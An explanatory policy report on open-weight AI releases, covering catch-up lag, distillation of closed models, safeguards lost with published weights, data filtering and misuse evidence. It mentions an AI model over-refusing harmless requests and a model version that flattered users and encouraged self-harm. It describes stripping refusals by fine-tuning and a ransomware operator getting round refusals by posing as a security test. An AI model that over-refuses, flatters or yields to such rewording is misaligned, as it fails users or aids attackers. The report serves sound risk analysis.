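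Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the next model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If other developers do the same, a low hacking score will no longer show whether a developer was unable to build the ability or chose to remove it.

### Why followers catch up within months

Matching an existing model takes far less computing than building the first one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even with a large error, Kimi K2.5 would still have taken much less computing.

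Some of the saving comes from better methods and training text, which spread quickly because companies such as DeepSeek publish much of what they learn. Developers who follow also know which approaches worked, so they waste less computing on ones that don't.

Further training of an existing model can also close a gap quickly. Maier reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. This took the company from the level of GPT-5.5 to that of Claude Fable 5.1 in about three months.

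Developers who are behind can also train their models on answers from the leading ones. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 covers only the computing used to train that model. If part of its training text came from a closed model, the estimate leaves out what another developer spent to build the closed model.

### The dispute over training on closed models' answers

It is normal for developers to distill their own models, but Anthropic objects when competitors secretly distill Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and it does not offer Claude in China.

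More accusations followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven kinds of harm and accuses seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that operators that Anthropic links to Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, mainly to obtain the reasoning of two Claude Opus models. It also reports that some developers secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and some bought transcripts from resellers. In the same month, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models.

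Anthropic argues that distillation lets a company come close to the best models in a fraction of the time and cost. It also warns that these companies have released the resulting models without comparable safeguards, which makes the models more dangerous in biology and hacking.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It agrees that distillation can help a developer a great deal in an area where it has no training process of its own, and so help it catch up faster. But it argues that the gains vary widely between abilities, and that most distillation is fairly harmless work in which a model cleans up and refines text the developer already has.

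If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, and the 151 million linked to Alibaba would total about 300 billion. These shares are small, but developers use much less text in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and work as an agent, and good examples are most valuable then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' accusations show how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence.

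Distillation may also leave gaps in what a model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This would make sense if closed models refuse to write attacks, because a model distilled from them cannot learn from answers they never give. But Anthropic says Z.ai did distil the hacking abilities of leading American models, so refusals have not always prevented it.

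Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Without the reasoning, a model trained on Claude's answers has only the final answers to learn from and has to learn how to reach them on its own. But Anthropic calls its evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects. A company that loses access to Claude can also switch to another developer's model.

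These measures should eventually show how much distillation matters. If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, the lag should grow for models that developers train after October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too early to count, because Moonshot AI announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's report.

### Why a lag of a few months can still matter

Closed models improve so fast that a model a few months behind can be much less capable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 eleven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 4.5 times those of Opus 4.6. A developer eleven weeks behind would have had a model only as capable as Opus 4.6 when GPT-5.5 came out.

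Kimi K3.1 Pro's position changed quickly too. When Moonshot AI announced it in October, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index.

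The published lags also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before customers could use it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December, measured from that earlier date, was about five months rather than three. Open-weight developers may also hold back models, but those who publish soon after training have a smaller hidden lead.

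A subscription to a closed model can also include web search, a place to run code and an agent program that the developer has adjusted to the model. Most tests leave this advantage out. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and the same token limits for each test. That is a fair way to compare models, but someone who downloads only the weights has to find or build the other parts. These parts affect performance. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores for the same models, which CAISI attributes to differences in instructions, agent software and token limits.

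## What a developer can no longer do once the weights are public

A company that runs a closed model uses safeguards to limit harmful use. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it controls the system around the model, including customer accounts and the filters that check each answer. When a developer publishes the weights, they include only the refusal training, and anyone who downloads them can change that training.

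### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's servers | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work, though clever wording can get round them | Work if the host runs the original weights | Work until the user changes the weights |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer runs them | Only if the host adds them | Only if the user installs them |
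| Identity checks | The developer can require them | Only if the host requires them | None |
| Logs | The developer can search them | The host may keep them | Only the user has them |
| Account bans | The developer can ban a user | The host can, but the user can go elsewhere | Nobody can ban the user |
| Updates | Reach all users at once | Reach users if the host installs them | Reach the user who installs them |
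| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Ends access only at hosts that agree | Impossible |

Anyone with the weights can remove trained refusals by training the model further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have made thousands of text models with disabled safeguards this way.

Models also differ a lot in what they refuse before anyone modifies them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling, the American company's first open-weight model, with others on FORTRESS, a test that includes harmful requests worded to get past refusals. Inkling scored 78% on these requests and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, scored 96%, but it scored only 55% on the test's harmless requests, where every other model scored at least 90%. A model that refuses more harmful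 requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

Because refusals sometimes fail, companies add filters, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling occasionally goes along with role-play or indirect requests about harmful topics. It advises companies that build on the model to add content filters, usage limits and monitoring, but Inkling's licence doesn't require them to. Someone who runs Inkling privately can leave the filters out.

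Identity checks, logs and bans all depend on customers having an account. Google could limit Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted cybersecurity specialists at first because it runs the model itself. Anthropic could count the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba because they passed through its servers. When another company hosts an open-weight model, that company decides whom to admit and what to record, and the developer normally sees none of it. A user banned by one host can try others, and needs to find only one that doesn't vet its customers. GLM 5.3 Flash had 26 hosts within three weeks of its release.

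These safeguards are far from perfect on a developer's own service. Distillers could still reach Claude through fraudulent accounts, but Anthropic could at least close those accounts and tighten its checks afterwards.

A developer that relies on such measures can release a hosted model that it would consider too dangerous without them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) placed Muse Spark 1.1 at the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Meta released the model in July because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". In August, Fortune reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Any safeguards that run on Meta's servers would not apply to a downloaded copy, so the argument for publishing has to be based on what people could do with the weights alone.

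### Why nobody can take a release back

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August it published gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies they had already downloaded.

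A developer can withdraw a hosted model abruptly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

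A developer of open-weight models also loses track of where they go. The developer can build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model or its output, but ordinary changes such as quantization and fine-tuning can make the pattern undetectable. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights which model descends from which, but doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues.

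A developer can share a model without giving up all control. It can keep some of the layers on a server and let users run the rest, but the two parts then have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Encryption can let users run a model without reading its weights, but this is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, far fewer than the 3 billion in even a phone model of that size. Casper and colleagues see such methods mainly as intermediate steps before a full release.

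### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

A developer cannot correct a release later, so it has to estimate beforehand what the worst users could do with the model. Developers had usually reported how often the unmodified model refused harmful requests, but that is a poor guide to what it can do once somebody has removed the refusals. To estimate this for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made versions of the model that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

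OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice enough meaningful help to create a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The modified model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

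The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests, even when DeepSeek's could search the web. The other two open-weight models had come out too late for those tests. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web search.

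In hacking, the modified model did no better than o3 on any test. Its gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error. Both models failed in all the simulated computer networks unless they received hints, so those networks could not show which model was better. But less than a year later, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete an attack on a simulated network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

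A skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than Wallace and colleagues did in their study, because they had little training material for some skills and used simple software around the model. They did not modify the other open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Some scores had margins of error of several points, and most tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

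A more basic problem is that OpenAI relied heavily on marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. But every release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the best existing open-weight model, and each developer considers 3 points acceptable. After ten releases, the best open-weight model scores 30 points higher, though no single increase looked large. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

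### What other developers have published

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, one from each of the ten most popular developers. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by modifying its model. The other nine developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, LG, Z.ai and the Chinese research group GSAI-ML) did not mention such tests, though some may have run them without reporting them. Six of the ten mentioned removing unsafe training data, often in only a few sentences. None reported training the model to resist modification or releasing it in stages.

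Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and published an assessment of the model's risks, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on 31 July. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and modified the model to estimate its worst-case abilities. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company was judging the marginal risk of its own product. It also said that matching existing models was not sufficient, so it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

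For its next model, the company tried a staged release. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model would first run only on the company's own service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. By 1 December Amazon was listing the model among open-weight models. A staged release lets testers look for serious faults while the developer can still fix them, but a week is too short to learn much about how customers misuse a model.

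Governments can also test a model before its release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but their assessment covered only hacking.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If users can remove refusals, a developer might do better to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. Researchers first tried to erase such knowledge from finished models, but according to Casper and colleagues, independent testers could usually restore it with at most a few hundred steps of further training. The erasing seems mostly to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the weights.

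O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material before training instead. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, software searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

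They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. That was more than ten times as much training as models with protection added after training could withstand. Even harmless further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added protection, but it did not bring back the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

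Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and texts, which cover fields besides biology, cost more than $200,000 to put together, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to produce.

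Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another protection, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, stopped them from doing so. But no combination of protections withstood both further training and supplied text.

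O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model, but a beginner may not understand a paper that a model could explain. A model without background knowledge may, like a human beginner, be worse at finding and using the right papers, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

The method seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small part of the training text. It does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, since neither takes special knowledge. It is also difficult to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

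The strength of the filter probably matters too. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology scores when they compared it with the closed o4-mini. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text is much milder than removing it.

### Newer work on filtering

Several papers from 2026 build on this approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filters that remove single tokens instead of whole documents. It argues that a developer could teach the removed material to a separate version of the model fairly cheaply, while doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports tests with models of up to 1.8 billion weights, which suggest that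 filtering reduces unwanted abilities more in larger models. That would help developers, whose models are usually much larger than the ones researchers can afford to train.

Developers of models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, for example, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. But further training on the excluded genomes can restore some of the missing abilities.

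Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training steps that make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, which was medicine in their experiments. To bring a model of one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger.

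Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They dispute that filtering the training text itself makes a model resistant to tampering, though their attacks were much shorter than the original 10,000 steps. If they are right, a developer cannot conclude that a model is hard to modify just because its training text was filtered.

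For now, these protections can make misuse slower and more expensive but cannot rule it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models with published weights might enable serious misuse even with safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper that supports responsible open releases, describes protections inside the model as at an early stage and technically demanding.

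### What researchers and users gain

Because O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of their *Deep Ignorance* models, Rosati and colleagues could modify them and challenge the result. With a closed model, outsiders can usually study only the answers, and they depend on the developer for access. They cannot trace the calculations behind an answer or test how easily further training would change the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier.

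Thinking Machines argues that all models reflect their developers' assumptions and biases, and that open weights let others inspect and change them. But the weights alone do not show where a bias came from, and developers usually keep the training text secret. Casper and colleagues say that some developers of open-weight models also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of safety testing. They want developers to publish their methods and test results along with the weights.

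The loss of control that worries developers also benefits users. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had no say. A company that had built its product on a downloaded model could have kept running it after the developer withdrew it.

Companies also want the weights for privacy. Amazon says customers asked for models they could run on their own hardware or adapt with their own data. Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses accept higher costs and a weaker model than the best closed ones to keep their data in house. But when the text stays with the user, the developer cannot notice when someone uses the model to plan a crime.

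## Misuse, defence and who bears the risk

Removing a model's refusals harms nobody until someone uses the result. To judge a release, researchers therefore try to estimate its marginal risk.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a test with six steps, which they adapted from computer security. One of their examples is the use of open-weight models to search software for flaws:

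1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out. Here, lone hackers, small groups or governments would use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until it crashes. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
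3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to find flaws automatically. A closed model was not clearly safer, because its developer cannot easily tell an attacker's request from a programmer's.
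5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and will use them, and that stronger models will not tip the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding flaws but considerable for fake sexual images. They applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found that six had not completed every step. Those six may still have been right, but they did not show that open-weight models had made anything worse. The test does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

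### Why the answer changes as models improve

The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date because recent events have weakened its assumptions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement. The count does not show how many of these flaws were found by a model, but defenders have many more to fix.

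The evidence for step four has also changed. Kimi K3 can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network by itself, and attempts have become cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though a weaker model may fail every time.

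Marginal risk can also fall. Once people can download a model that writes convincing scam emails, releasing another model of the same quality adds almost no risk.

### How misuse comes to light

Developers of closed models can count the misuse they catch on their own services. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Developers have no such record when people run models on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers cannot trace a harmful case back to its source. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped to write the framework, so the admission comes from a company with an interest in open releases.

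Police may find a model on a computer they seize, and researchers sometimes come across a criminal's unprotected server. Otherwise, they usually see only the result, such as an email or a fake photo, and can rarely tell which model produced it.

Misuse of closed models is easier to detect than misuse of private copies, which distorts the record. Suppose criminals misuse each 1,000 times. If developers catch 30% of the cases involving closed models and investigators trace 1% of those involving private copies, the record will contain 300 cases of the first kind and 10 of the second. Criminals may also prefer closed models because they are stronger and don't require expensive hardware. We can't tell from the published cases how much of the difference comes from this preference and how much from detection.

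### Fraud

Scams are so common that a rise due to AI would be hard to detect. About 3 in 10 American adults have lost money or personal information to a scam, according to a poll reported in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026). Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), which counts only people who lost money, gives a figure of 17%. Neither figure separates scams made with AI from the rest. Few victims tell the police or the federal government, so official statistics miss most scams.

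Most documented cases of AI misuse involve closed models, because their developers report them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude to defraud people. A scammer running a model on their own machine would not appear in such a report, and the victim could not tell what software wrote the messages.

In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link in emails that closed models had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The models therefore made expert-quality deception cheap, but no more effective than an expert's. Many small downloadable models can now write a good email, so a new release adds little to this risk. Some defences work whoever wrote the text. Kapoor and colleagues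 mention filters in email services and operating systems, and a bank can delay an unusual payment without knowing how the scammer persuaded the customer.

### Sexual abuse images

The case against open weights is clearest for models that generate images. People made fake sexual images long before these models existed, and by 2020 a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open weights made it possible to fine-tune an image model on photos of a particular person and then share it with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so controlling them is no longer realistic, but websites can still remove the images and the models fine-tuned to make them.

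The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts can count only material that people share where the analysts can find it, so they miss images that someone makes at home and keeps. Victims of blackmail are also often too ashamed to report it.

Closed models can cause the same harm if their developers allow it. In January 2026 people used Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, to turn photos of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million of them in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group could make this estimate because Grok posted the images publicly. After protests, X restricted the feature for all users.

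### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the best-documented kind of misuse, and most of the detailed cases involve models on someone else's servers. Anthropic describes a criminal group that broke into a software provider and took access tokens (digital keys) belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. Its agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. These groups used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic, which can report only the misuse it detects, found no such attacks with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It says safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks.

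Two cases reported by people outside the AI developers came to light because criminals left servers open to the internet. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described a group that had targeted an estimated 62 organisations using commercial models it reached through OpenRouter. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. Open-weight models may make such tricks easier to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study these models for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

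The second server belonged to an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that most of the attempts failed. The operator scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success. The successful break-ins relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched program. The operator used OpenCode, an agent program that works with both closed and open-weight models, so its presence alone does not show which kind of model the operator used.

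Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reports a much larger campaign, in which a hacker took passwords, tokens and keys from organisations including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. Smaller institutions are also targets. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes a November 2026 investigation of a ransomware attack that a human and an AI agent carried out together.

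So far, ordinary people do not seem to be suffering more cyberattacks. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared Epoch AI and Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected since Claude Fable 5 launched. In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* suggested that AI had become a normal part of ransomware. Both findings can be true, because criminals can use AI in most of their attacks without carrying out more of them. Ransomware also mainly hits organisations, so a poll of individuals may miss it.

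The polls are good evidence against a sudden wave of harm to the public, but weak evidence about open weights. Fable 5 is a closed model with strict safeguards, and a downloadable model with the same hacking ability could have a different effect. Three months is also a short time for criminals to change their methods.

### Help towards biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack. Models have since improved a great deal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

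Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little experience laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Some could use closed language models and others only the internet. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The models made no measurable difference to this main result, but the people using them did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and today's models are much stronger than those in the trial.

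Anthropic says it has disrupted biological misuse on its service. A person who seeks the same help from a model on their own machine alerts nobody. Fraud investigators can start from the victims, but an attempt to make a biological weapon has no victims until it succeeds.

### Why people disagree about the danger

People who consider the danger severe think mostly about rare attacks with enormous consequences. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that a capable model on local hardware would be the perfect assistant for a group seeking weapons of mass destruction, because nobody could detect the misuse or enforce any safeguards. Even a release that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people by only 1 in 10,000 would add an expected 100 deaths a year. No poll or crime statistic would show that increase in risk, and the developer could not withdraw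 the model after the first attack.

People who think the danger is overstated reply that anyone can make up a probability of 1 in 10,000. They want evidence that models remove a real obstacle for attackers. Lack of information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and practical skill, and the authorities can intervene when someone tries to get the materials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people will misuse AI but warns that drastic controls have serious drawbacks. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

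Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers seriously, also say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones. A large increase in common harms such as fraud and hacking should eventually appear in surveys and insurance claims. So far, the polls since June support the sceptics. For biological weapons, a few years without an attack provide little evidence about a small yearly risk. Laboratory trials using newer models with their refusals removed would be more informative.

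### The months before an ability spreads

New abilities usually appear in closed models some months before they appear in models anyone can download. Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She argues that trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation forever will fail. The first model with that ability may need a world-class data centre, but the cost of matching it falls so quickly that a government would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. She thinks governments should use the interval to prepare instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case for reducing the harm from abilities that will spread anyway.

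Toner suggests defending against hacking by training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She also supports limited delays to open releases, and tests that give earlier warning of new abilities.

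Defenders have used some of the time since April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure critical software, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

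Commey's formula shows when a head start is long enough:

*chance of being ready in time = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × T))*

Here *T* is the number of years before the model becomes public. The defender's rate, *d*, is one divided by the average number of years it needs to prepare, so a defender that needs six months on average has a *d* of 2. The attackers' rate, *a*, is one divided by the average number of years they need to obtain an equivalent model by other means, such as theft or a foreign release. The table uses Commey's illustrative value of 0.95 for *a*, which means attackers need just over a year on average.

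| Time the defender needs on average | Chance with a 6-month head start | Chance with a 12-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% |

Nobody has measured these rates, so the percentages are only examples, but they show that a head start of a few months can be enough for a well-staffed company and far too short for a slow one. AISI estimates the lag in hacking at four to seven months, which is close to the table's shorter head start.

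Hospitals have missed such a deadline before. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many organisations are still slow to install fixes. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that they had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in internet-facing devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so. According to the 2026 edition, which Clyde & Co cites, attackers got in through unpatched flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen passwords in 13%.

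A small firm can still benefit without doing anything itself if the makers of its browser, phones and cloud software use the interval to fix security flaws and send out the fixes as automatic updates. A hospital scanner running software that its maker no longer updates gets no such protection, however long the interval is.

The argument is weakest for threats that cannot be patched. If a teenager's classmate makes a fake nude photo of them, six months' warning helps only if schools and websites have used it to prepare a faster response. Some biological defences exist, but building up vaccine production or disease monitoring takes years. Toner admits that the interval may be too short, that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous, and that several threats could arrive at once. She still thinks preparation is a better use of effort than trying to block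 access indefinitely.

### Who gains and who is harmed

Downloadable models mostly benefit different people from those they may harm. The user saves money and keeps documents private, and the developer gains customers or prestige. The person in a fake photo, or the patient whose operation a hospital cancels after a cyberattack, had no part in the decision to release or use the model. Victims or the police can ask the company that runs a closed service to close an offender's account and keep the logs, but if the offender used a private copy, they have to find the offender first.

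Commey argues that developers' own interests can lead them to release models too freely or restrict them too much. Developers that publish weights may be too free with them because misuse harms other people, while those that sell access may be too restrictive because they earn money from subscriptions and lose nothing when defenders can't use the model.

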